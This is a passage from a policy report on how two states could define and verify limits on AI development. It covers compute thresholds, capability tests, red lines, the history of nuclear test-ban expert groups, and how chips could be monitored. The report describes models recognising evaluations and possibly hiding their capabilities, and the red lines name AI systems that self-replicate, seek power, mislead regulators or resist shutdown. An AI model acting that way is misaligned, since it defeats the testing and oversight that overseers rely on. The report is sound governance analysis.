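| 3.2× | Prices of open models | 6.1 × 10²³ | 19 months |
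| 6× | High end, *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1.8 × 10²³ | 12 months |
| 60× | MIRI | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 5 months |

None of these rates is reliable enough to write into a treaty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual pairs of models and finds gains of 2 to 400 times a year, using a method it describes as quite unreliable. Epoch AI's literature review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, warns against trusting the specific numbers. There may not even be a single rate. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the measured gain came from one design change, the move to the "transformer" architecture used in modern language models. The gain also depends on the size of the run. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, it might be only twentyfold over a decade, compared with an earlier overall estimate of 22,000-fold. A run of that size is far too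 small for a treaty to regulate, but the finding is a reason to doubt that one yearly figure will suit every cap.

Even the slowest rate in the table would outrun a fixed cap within three years, so A and B would need to keep lowering it, which gets harder each time. Barnett points out that under a lower cap, smaller groups of chips can carry out a forbidden run, so monitors must find and watch those too. If a single consumer chip were ever enough, limits on compute would probably stop working. MIRI proposes restricting the research that produces the gains, but the treaty would then also have to define that research, which is much harder to count than compute.

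Developers can also stay below a threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model that has already been trained, and using more computing power on each answer. The last needs no extra training. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in one that works through many attempts first. The European and American thresholds don't count the computing used to produce answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

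Hooker is right about a compute threshold used on its own, but most defenders of compute thresholds no longer propose that. Ansari treats them as an easy way to pick out models that need closer examination. The AI Act already works much like this. A company whose model is above 10²⁵ operations can argue that it is not dangerous, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and the Commission can change the threshold without amending the Act. A and B could copy that arrangement, though they would have to agree on who makes the decisions that the Commission makes under the Act.

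### Capability tests

The closer look means testing what a model can do. The leading companies have written their own thresholds for this in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, partly overlaps with these documents. The table compares the 2025 versions at the first level that calls for special safeguards against biological misuse.

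| Document | Who gets the help | What crosses the line |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with basic relevant training | Meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale, judged in reference scenarios |
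| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Malicious actors generally | Each company sets its own risk tiers |

These thresholds are similar, but a treaty could not use them interchangeably. A well-funded group without any scientists might count under Google DeepMind's wording but not under Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's threshold uses expected harm, which depends on how many people would try to use the model and how well the police would stop them. OpenAI's fixed comparison with 2021 has a practical advantage, because if testers compared each new model with whatever was already available, small increases in capability could add up to a large one without any single model crossing the threshold. The EU code sets the procedure but lets companies choose their own thresholds, so two firms can both comply while using different ones.

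In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each activated stronger biological safeguards for a new model. Neither had shown that its model had crossed the capability threshold for those safeguards, but both said they could no longer rule it out. This was sensible for a company acting on its own, but it would be awkward in a treaty. If doubt is enough to trigger a restriction, one state can accuse another's companies of a breach without evidence, but if proof is required, a developer gains by testing badly.

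Testing is also difficult because models can often distinguish tests from real use. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave several models a mixture of test and real transcripts. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human baseline. A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would with a real user, or hide what it can do. Its developer might also train it to do badly on biology questions that look like an examination. A good score is therefore fairly strong evidence that a model has a capability, but a limit on dangerous capabilities depends on poor scores, which are only weak evidence that a model lacks one.

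Testers can partly correct for this by removing a model's safeguards, giving it more training on the task, or disguising the test as ordinary work. All of these need closer access to the model, which Beijing has resisted and companies everywhere dislike. Governments' AI safety institutes have begun testing models jointly, but they have not agreed on a score at which a model becomes too dangerous. Barnett doubts that anyone could set one yet, because it is hard to translate a benchmark result into a level of risk. At the UN meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards for measuring capabilities, Xinhua reports.

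### Red lines

Campaigners and scientists have mostly started from the other end, by naming outcomes that nobody should allow. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are track-two meetings, that is, talks between non-officials, and bring together senior scientists from China and the West. They took place in Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025. At the Beijing meeting the participants proposed five red lines, which appear in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

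- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions to unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

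The scientists wrote "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" where a treaty would need thresholds. They knew these thresholds still had to be defined, and asked for testing methods before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing the red lines. They also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, and developers to bear the burden of showing that their systems were safe. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice, added that developers should make this case to their own governments. The red lines therefore depend on the other two methods. The last red line, on deception, is especially hard to enforce because a system that crosses it would also distort the tests for the others.

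The Beijing list showed that prominent Chinese and Western scientists could agree on a text. They presented it to senior Chinese officials the next day, and *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes the officials as enthusiastic. Their enthusiasm did not commit them to anything, however, and the account comes from an organisation that supports the dialogues.

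In September 2025 two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The organisers do not endorse a particular list of red lines, but they give examples. Some concern uses of AI, such as handing it nuclear launch decisions, mass surveillance, and weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Others concern what systems can do, such as replicating themselves without authorisation or resisting shutdown.

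On biological weapons, the campaign's example is narrower than the Beijing list. The organisers suggest a ban on *deploying* systems that facilitate weapons of mass destruction, whereas the scientists in Beijing wrote that no system should give such help. A company that built a model with this ability and kept it for its own staff might comply with the first rule but break the second. This matters because a thief could copy the model before anyone deployed it.

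The nuclear weapons example is the closest to settled. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That rule needs no threshold, and neither government had to give up anything it wanted to keep. A ban on "superintelligence" would be difficult even to word, because since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence" as its name for all AI, and Beijing does not use the term that way.

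The campaign's organisers suggested two ways to meet their deadline. The General Assembly could welcome a set of red lines and invite negotiations, or a group of willing states could start treaty talks with a joint ministerial statement. By July 2026 the organisers had spoken to diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops. They report that the same six areas of risk came up each time, including biological and other mass-casualty weapons, offensive hacking and loss of control. This is encouraging, but people who accept an invitation to discuss red lines are likely to favour them, and a list of topics is the easiest part to agree on.

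Governments had not reached the agreement by early December 2026, though support in the UN had grown. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called in September for common red lines and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres asked states at a summit in Barbados on 23 November to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. That framework would be due in late 2027 and would not have to include any red lines. The United States is the largest obstacle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security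 Council* (2026).

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon

Negotiators faced a similar problem with chemical weapons, because many poisons have ordinary uses and someone can always invent a new one. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, deals with this by separating what it bans from what it monitors.

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and holds types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Chlorine is legal for water treatment, for example, but it is a chemical weapon when dropped from helicopters to harm people, as international investigators concluded Syrian government forces had done. A state that stored far more of a nerve agent than its laboratories could use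 would also be in breach, whatever it said about its intentions.

Monitoring uses three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as sarin, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 covers riskier industrial chemicals, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics. Each schedule has its own rules on what states must declare and what inspectors may visit. A chemical that is on none of the lists, such as chlorine, is still illegal to use as a weapon.

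The parties can change the schedules without amending the main treaty. A state proposes the change, and the treaty's Executive Council makes a recommendation. If no party objects within 90 days, the change goes through without ratification. If one does, all the members decide at their conference.

The parties first used this procedure to change the schedules after attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok nerve agent in March 2018. The schedules did not list the agent, but it already counted as a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion. The parties added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. That is quick for a treaty with 193 parties, but if efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall to about a twelfth in the same time.

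Some of this design would transfer fairly well to AI. A and B could define a ban on using AI for biological weapons by purpose, and put compute figures, test methods and scores in an annex that a technical body could revise. The purpose clause would cover new techniques until the annex was updated, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's did with Novichok. The rule about types and quantities also has a possible counterpart. If a laboratory declared a small model for designing medicines but ran 50,000 chips for three months, inspectors could ask why it needed that much compute.

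The central idea transfers less well, because a developer of a general-purpose model usually has no harmful purpose. The danger comes from what someone else later does with the model, or from the system acting in ways that nobody intended. A purpose criterion would cover a government that trained a model to design pathogens, but not a company that carelessly released a capable model. To cover the company as well, A and B would need a duty that applies whatever the developer intends, such as testing before release.

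A capability is also harder to identify than a molecule. Competent laboratories can agree that a sample is sarin, but two teams testing the same model may reach different answers because one asked better questions. The body that runs the chemical treaty has started on a narrower task. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, its March 2026 report began a list of ways people might misuse AI to make chemical weapons. The body's chemists can at least judge which of these would matter.

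### Settling definitions early, or getting them wrong

Chatham House argues that states should start now, because a crisis leaves little time, and agree on the main obligations and on technical and political language while they are still working on a first draft. It also suggests deciding in advance what action crossing a red line would trigger, such as reporting a threat. The 1986 nuclear accident conventions support the case for settling language early, because they left the term "radiological safety significance" undefined.

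Early definitions can also be wrong. The one in the American executive order of October 2023 was based only on training compute. Less than a year later, OpenAI released o1, a model that owed much of its strength to working longer on each answer. The president could revoke the order with a signature, but a treaty with the same definition would have been much harder to change, and companies would by then have arranged their work around it.

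Some parts of a definition go out of date faster than others, so A and B do not have to settle them all at once. They could agree soon on what counts as one training run, which operations to include and how to report them, because those answers will be useful whatever the limit turns out to be. They could also run the same biological tests on the same model and compare results, without giving the scores any legal effect. They can settle the figures later. MIRI's draft allows its thresholds to change during and after negotiations, and Finke proposes that a new organisation spend a fixed period working out when the parties should relax a limit.

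A and B should settle early what happens when they cannot agree on a change. If a new cap needs both governments' consent, the old one stays in force until they agree, and efficiency gains will loosen it every month. The government that wants looser limits then only has to keep refusing. They could instead write in a cap that falls each year unless both agree to hold it, so that the government wanting looser limits would need the other's consent. But estimates of efficiency gains run from two to sixty times a year, so they would be guessing at how fast the cap should fall. Companies would also fight such a clause, because the compute behind the largest models is growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

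## Expert groups that establish the technical facts

A and B cannot bargain sensibly over a falling compute cap if one believes that training efficiency doubles each year and the other believes it rises sixtyfold. Governments have often given this kind of problem to a group of experts, before or during the talks, so that both delegations can work from the same figures.

The wording of the group's mandate, the written question it has to answer, determines whether technical expertise is enough to answer it. "What is the smallest training run that monitors could detect from outside a data centre?" is a question for engineers. The answer to "Could monitors detect enough?" also depends on how much cheating a government would tolerate, and engineers have no special authority on that.

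Governments can staff an expert group with delegates, who know what their governments would accept but may have to follow instructions. Or they can let an international body choose experts who serve in a personal capacity, whose findings are more credible but easier to ignore. When members disagree, they can publish only what everyone accepts, record minority views, or attach a separate statement from each side. Expert groups more often give negotiators figures with margins of error, or a design for a monitoring system and an estimate of what it would miss, than treaty language.

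### Geneva, summer 1958

American governments had insisted since 1946 that an arms agreement without controls was worthless, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban nuclear weapons first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides work out how to detect secret nuclear tests before diplomats discussed a ban. Khrushchev accepted the proposal in May, although he saw it as a delaying tactic and argued that technical experts could not solve political problems, as the historian Barth recounts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*.

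The two governments had different ideas of what they had agreed to. Eisenhower had called such studies "necessary preliminaries" to carrying out political decisions. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviet side took this to mean that a treaty would follow and the studies were a formality, whereas the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible. The Americans sent three physicists to what became known as the Conference of Experts, with junior diplomats as observers, while the Soviet scientists brought a senior diplomat.

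Experts from eight countries met from 1 July to 21 August. They argued for two days over a Soviet demand that success oblige everyone to stop nuclear testing. The Soviet delegation then asked for a day's delay, apparently to consult Moscow, and dropped the demand. The experts went on to settle which signals an explosion gives off, then which instruments would record them, and finally how many monitoring stations the world would need.

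Evidence sometimes changed delegates' positions at the conference. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a CIA account by Scoville, describes how the Soviet delegation presented theoretical figures for the distance at which microphones could detect an explosion in the air. Three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 recordings of real tests and showed that the true distances were much shorter. The Soviet delegation then accepted the Western draft with small changes.

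Underground tests were much harder, because the experts had data from only one, an American explosion called Rainier in September 1957. To tell explosions from earthquakes, they relied on a method called first motion. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so every distant station should first record an upward movement. An earthquake makes the ground move down first at some stations. The experts wanted a clear signal from at least five stations, which had to be closer together to identify weaker explosions.

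The size of the network therefore depended on the smallest explosion it had to identify. Two American physicists calculated that the world would need about 650 stations to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton, or 1,000 tonnes of TNT. The Soviet delegation had proposed 100 to 110. The conference adopted a proposal from William Penney, who led the British scientists, for 160 to 170 stations and a threshold of five kilotons. This plan would have left between 20 and 100 events a year above the threshold unidentified, and inspectors would have had to visit the sites. The West wanted inspections to be automatic, while the Soviet side wanted a veto over each one, and the experts did not settle the question.

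Penney's threshold was a political compromise as well as a technical one. Nothing in seismology makes five kilotons the right place to stop.

### The same data, read two ways

That October the United States exploded several more devices underground in Nevada. From the data, American seismologists concluded that the Geneva network would reliably identify only explosions of at least about 20 kilotons, rather than five. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data, but in November 1959 they agreed to another technical meeting, Technical Working Group 2.

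Barth read the transcripts. The delegations disagreed over the seismograph, over which scale of magnitude to use, and over which readings to leave out. The Soviet side excluded stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where the structure of the Earth weakens the signal. This raised the average. Each delegation then fitted its own line to the results, with *M* as the seismic magnitude and *Y* as the explosive yield in kilotons:

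American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

At one kiloton the formulas differ by about half a magnitude. This greatly changes the estimated number of earthquakes as strong as an explosion of that size, because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. The American scientists estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, and the Soviet scientists estimated 3,000. The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000.

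Richards and Zavales give the formulas that seismologists found later, after hundreds of tests. These formulas can be used to check both sides, but only roughly, because the magnitude scales do not match exactly.

| Yield | American formula, 1959 | Soviet formula, 1959 | Nevada, as reported in 1981 | Main Soviet test site, as reported in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.92 | 4.45 |
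| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.49 | 4.97 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 4.97 | 5.43 |

For a small explosion in Nevada, the later figure falls almost exactly halfway between the two. But the Americans were worried about tests on Soviet territory, where the signals turned out to be stronger than even the Soviet scientists had claimed. The American seismologist Carl Romney told Congress in 1959 that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be impossible to tell from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s, seismologists put the number at about zero.

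Barth found no sign that either government had told its scientists to distort the evidence, yet every one of them sided with their own country. Personal politics did not explain this. Hans Bethe, an American physicist, supported a test ban, but he made one harder to defend by presenting the theory that a state could muffle an explosion up to 300-fold if it set the bomb off in a huge cavern. The meeting ended with one annex of agreed improvements and three giving the separate views of the Soviet, British and American delegations.

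The argument did lead to better science. The US government increased its funding of seismology more than thirtyfold and helped set up about 125 standard stations around the world. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. But the Partial Test Ban Treaty had already left out underground tests, and governments carried out more than 1,500 of them over three decades.

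### A conference without an agreed question

A second conference, on preventing surprise attack, had a less clearly defined task than the Conference of Experts. It opened in Geneva on 10 November 1958 with five states from each alliance. The Soviet government sent generals as well as diplomats.

Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, had warned him that summer that the technical side was so bound up with military and political matters that studying it alone would not mean much, according to Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*. The American delegation nevertheless had instructions to discuss only technical and military questions, such as how inspectors or aircraft might spot preparations for an attack. Vasily Kuznetsov, the chief Soviet delegate, argued that no measure would be reliable unless states also banned nuclear weapons, closed foreign bases and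 cut their armies. In TASS's *USSR Note on Surprise Attack Conference* (1958), the Soviets complained that the Americans spoke of "reducing" the danger of attack, not "preventing" it.

The delegates never agreed on an agenda, and the conference adjourned on 18 December, as the N.Z. Press Association reported in *Conference at Geneva*. Moscow asked to resume in January. William Foster, who had led the American delegation, told the secretary of state that resuming on the same narrow basis would be useless, according to *Memorandum of Conversation Among John Foster Dulles, Department of State Officials*, in the official series Foreign Relations of the United States. But he thought the talks had revealed something about what the Soviet government valued, especially secrecy.

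Some Americans had also come to doubt their own proposal. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who advised the delegation, told Eisenhower that an inspection system would expose how American forces were deployed and protected, even if it failed to give warning of an attack (*Memorandum of Conference with the President*, in the same series). At the time, the delegation had been submitting papers in favour of such a system.

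An explosion leaves physical traces, so anyone with the right instruments can tell whether one happened. Preparations for a surprise attack, however, look much like preparations for defence, and experts cannot measure the difference until governments agree on what counts as a threat.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva created a standing body of seismologists, usually called the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE). Governments chose the members, who attended as national delegates. Their mandate was narrower than the 1958 mandate. According to Console's *The GSE Story*, it covered a network of stations, the means of exchanging data between them, and the facilities and money this would require. The Group designed a monitoring system but did not rule on whether it was good enough for a treaty.

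The Group tested its designs in three worldwide trials, called GSETT-1 to GSETT-3.

| Trial | Dates | Countries | What they exchanged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSETT-1 | Late 1984 | 37 | Mainly short readings, such as when a wave arrived and how strong it was | The exchange worked, but analysts could not match many signals to an event |
| GSETT-2 | April–June 1991 | 34 | Full recordings as well, through four data centres | Daily bulletins, though the system was complicated to run |
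| GSETT-3 | From January 1995 | 60 | Continuous recordings, sent to one data centre | More than 99,000 recorded events by February 2000 |

Each trial exposed problems that the Group could correct in the next one. According to the Group's report, issued by the United Nations, it began planning GSETT-2 in 1987 to test whether stations could extract data quickly, send it to the centres and get results back. Participants had to write detailed instructions, buy equipment and hold preliminary tests before the main run. GSETT-2 used four centres, which turned out to be more than the work needed, and GSETT-3 had only one.

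Formal negotiations on a complete test ban began in Geneva in January 1994. By March the seismologists had given the negotiating committee a plan, the *Report of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts* (1994), published by the United Nations. While diplomats were still negotiating the treaty text, the Group wrote specifications for the treaty's seismic stations and tested them in the GSETT-3 trial. According to a later United Nations document, the Group also began removing stations the treaty would not use from the trial and asking other countries to add stations it would use.

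The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 took over much of this work. Its seismic network has 50 primary stations that send data continuously, 120 auxiliary stations that send it on request, and a single international data centre. The total of 170 stations is about what Penney had proposed in 1958. Ringdal (1996) considered seismology the most developed of the treaty's four monitoring technologies and gave the Group much of the credit. As the Group's scientific secretary, Ringdal was not a neutral judge, but the negotiators' choices support his assessment.

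### What experts could and could not settle

Khrushchev's objection has held up fairly well, and VEREX later had the same limit with biological weapons. Scientists never told the two governments how many inspections to accept, and the governments were still arguing over the number in 1963. Better seismology also did not guarantee that a treaty would enter into force. The 1996 treaty needs ratification by 44 named states, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

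However, the experts of 1958 did change their governments' positions. Scoville counted three Soviet concessions: sampling flights over Soviet territory with foreign observers on board, 15 to 20 monitoring posts inside the country, and inspection in principle. Moscow had resisted such access for years and may have found it easier to grant as part of a technical report. The inspection principle also outlasted the disputed figures. An American official pointed out early in 1959 that nobody had challenged the rule that inspectors must check any event the instruments could not identify, and that only the estimated number of such events had changed.

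The Group of Scientific Experts also worked under less pressure than the scientists of 1959, who knew that each reading they accepted could help or harm a treaty under negotiation. For most of its first 18 years, the Group had no treaty talks to influence, so delegates lost little by admitting that a method had failed. They also had many more tests to learn from, and the Cold War had ended by the time of the last two trials, so the difference in mandate can't fully explain why the Group did better.

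### The bodies that exist for AI

AI experts have a harder subject. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained people can check independently, and that nothing comparable can yet show what harm an AI system might do. This is a strong objection to a conference on whether a model is dangerous, but a weaker one to a conference on compute, because chips, electricity and arithmetic operations are physical or countable. If A and B asked their experts how monitors could detect a large training run, the meeting might resemble the first Geneva conference, but if they asked how to prevent a loss of control over AI, it could easily resemble the one on surprise attack.

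Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Hatz argues that a precedent can be useful even where the technologies differ, for example by showing what will not work. The history of nuclear test bans is useful in that way for judging the three main international bodies that study AI risks.

| Body | Who chooses the members | Whom they speak for | What they produce |
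|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Themselves | Yearly reports and shorter briefs |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair picks the writers, and governments nominate advisers | The writers speak for themselves | A yearly review of published research |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Each government sends its own institute | Their institutes | Joint tests and advice on methods |

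The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the widest political base. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States voting against. The members serve three-year terms and include two each from the United States and China. They may not recommend policies, and military AI is outside their remit.

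The panel released a preliminary report in July 2026 and has since begun publishing briefs on particular topics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). It must present its findings at every session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which next meets in May 2027. This gives its findings a regular audience of diplomats, which most scientific reports lack. But these diplomats are not negotiating limits on AI, so none of them is in a position to ask the panel how large a training run could escape detection. The panel also has no laboratories and no models of its own to test.

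The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. Around 30 governments, including China's, have nominated advisers who comment on drafts but do not control the text, so the report can describe disagreements without a diplomatic compromise. The United States backed the first full report in 2025 but not the second in 2026. The report estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of two to six each year. A and B need this kind of estimate, although the range is still too wide for a treaty. The report reviews only existing studies, so where researchers have not measured something, it can only note the gap.

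The network of AI safety institutes runs joint tests of AI models. Nine countries and the European Union formed it in November 2024 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science a year later. In the first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined the same Meta model for general knowledge, invented answers and ability in several languages. In the second, institutes tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and that people still had to check the work of AI models used as judges.

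The third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The institutes tested whether agents leaked private information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks. They found that results could change with apparently minor settings, such as how many attempts an agent got or how much text it could produce. This resembles the 1959 dispute over seismographs, except that the testers found the problem when no treaty depended on the results.

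Of the three, the network is the closest to a body that could serve negotiators. Like the Group of Scientific Experts, it consists of government specialists who try out methods together and compare what went wrong. But its exercises have been small and have mostly dealt with models that were not the most capable of their time. The network also has no mandate to design a monitoring system for an agreement. The most serious gap is that China was not a founding member and took no part in the three exercises, whereas the American and Soviet seismologists who disagreed bitterly in 1959 were studying the same explosions.

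Without waiting for the network to expand, A and B could each send a few specialists to a small group working on a question as limited as the one behind GSETT-1. For example, both teams could receive the same records of a finished training run and separately calculate how many operations it used. If their answers differed by a factor of three, they would have found a problem that negotiators need to know about, and neither government would have revealed a secret or conceded anything.

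## Trying out verification before a treaty exists

Comparing two estimates of one finished training run would be a small trial of verification. Governments seldom give up something valuable without verification. The Biological Weapons Convention was an exception, and the Soviet Union broke it on a large scale. The American vice president, JD Vance, said he did not know whether he would pause dangerous AI development, because China might carry on (quoted in Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*).

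Before accepting a cap, A would want evidence that monitors would probably find a forbidden training run in B before it ended, since a finished model is easy to copy. B would want evidence that the monitors could not steal its model weights or military secrets. These demands conflict, because giving monitors more access makes both detection and theft easier. Engineers can find out how serious the conflict is for a particular verification method by trying it in a real data centre, even without a treaty.

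### The main methods

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rate the feasibility of dozens of verification methods and estimate their lead times. "High" feasibility means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. The lead times cover design and installation, and assume political will like that in the United States after the September 2001 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call these assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings.

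| Method | What it can reveal | How a state might evade it | Feasibility and lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Who owns them and where they are | Leave existing chips off the list, or smuggle new ones | High, under 1 year |
| Visits to data centres | Whether the declared chips are there | Use a secret site | High, under 1 year |
| Limits on the links between groups of chips | Whether the chips could work together on a large run | Train with less communication | High, 1–2 years |
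| Secure monitors on or beside chips | What each chip is doing | Tamper with the monitor, or sabotage its design | Medium, 2–5 years |
| Repeating parts of a declared run | Whether the developer's records are true | Leave a run out, or split it into several | Medium, 1–5 years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects | Use a small, loyal team | High, under 1 year |
| Satellite images | Large undeclared sites | Build smaller sites, or disguise them | High, under 1 year |

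### Finding the chips

Outsiders have already found a fair number of AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI searched for large sites using permits, company documents and satellite images, and located those holding about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace many of the others, but perhaps a million would still be missing.

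New chips are easier to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record each chip as it left. Chips could also report their location by responding to signals from servers in known places, since a slower response suggests that the chip is farther away. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this is two to four years away. However, a state that extracted a chip's secret digital key could make another chip respond in its place.

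National intelligence agencies would have to look for whatever the register missed. Satellites can usually pick out a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooler as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. These limits come from a single analysis of public images, so intelligence agencies may do better, but the limits also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a state might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

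How much this matters depends on the cap. The following table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach various caps if each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 40 per cent of its usual maximum. Lower-precision arithmetic could roughly halve these times.

| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 79 years |
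| 10,000 | 3 days | 9½ months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days |

A site small enough to escape satellites would take years to exceed a cap of 10²⁷, but a site that looks like a hotel could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ in a month. As A and B lowered their cap to keep up with better training methods, they would rely less on satellites and more on registers, inspectors and informants.

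### Seeing what the chips do

Inspectors at a declared data centre can check serial numbers, seal equipment and install cameras. They can also watch the gates continuously, as American and Soviet inspectors did at each other's missile factories. None of this shows what the chips are computing, but close physical access can make up for much of the missing technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving inspectors continuous access to the chips at first, then using monitors built into the hardware once these are reliable. Barnett suggests that if the parties trusted no form of monitoring, they could switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it. They would then lose the income from the chips.

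A cheaper option is to limit the connections between chips. In a large training run, the chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's parameters, but a finished model that answers written questions can run on a small group of chips with little outside traffic. Engineers could therefore allow fast links within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow links between groups. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. But the limits would hamper legitimate services that handle video, and they will work less well as developers learn to train over slow connections.

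Software may also be able to recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports 95 per cent accuracy in tests where nobody was trying to deceive the software. Those tests are limited evidence of how well it would work against a hostile government, which could accept a 20 per cent slowdown to make its training look like ordinary use.

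The most ambitious proposals put a meter in the chip. H100s already have counters for arithmetic operations, but these are meant for finding faults, and an operator may be able to alter the readings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. If governments began now, secure meters might not be widespread until 2032 to 2034.

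Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the cables that leave the building, which avoids replacing the chips. Their monitor would compute hashes of all the data passing through and keep only those hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the data. Later it would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the original data inside a secure facility, where a computer would check whether the data match the declared work. Optical splitters would let the operator see exactly what the monitor receives, so neither side would have to trust a processor that the other controls.

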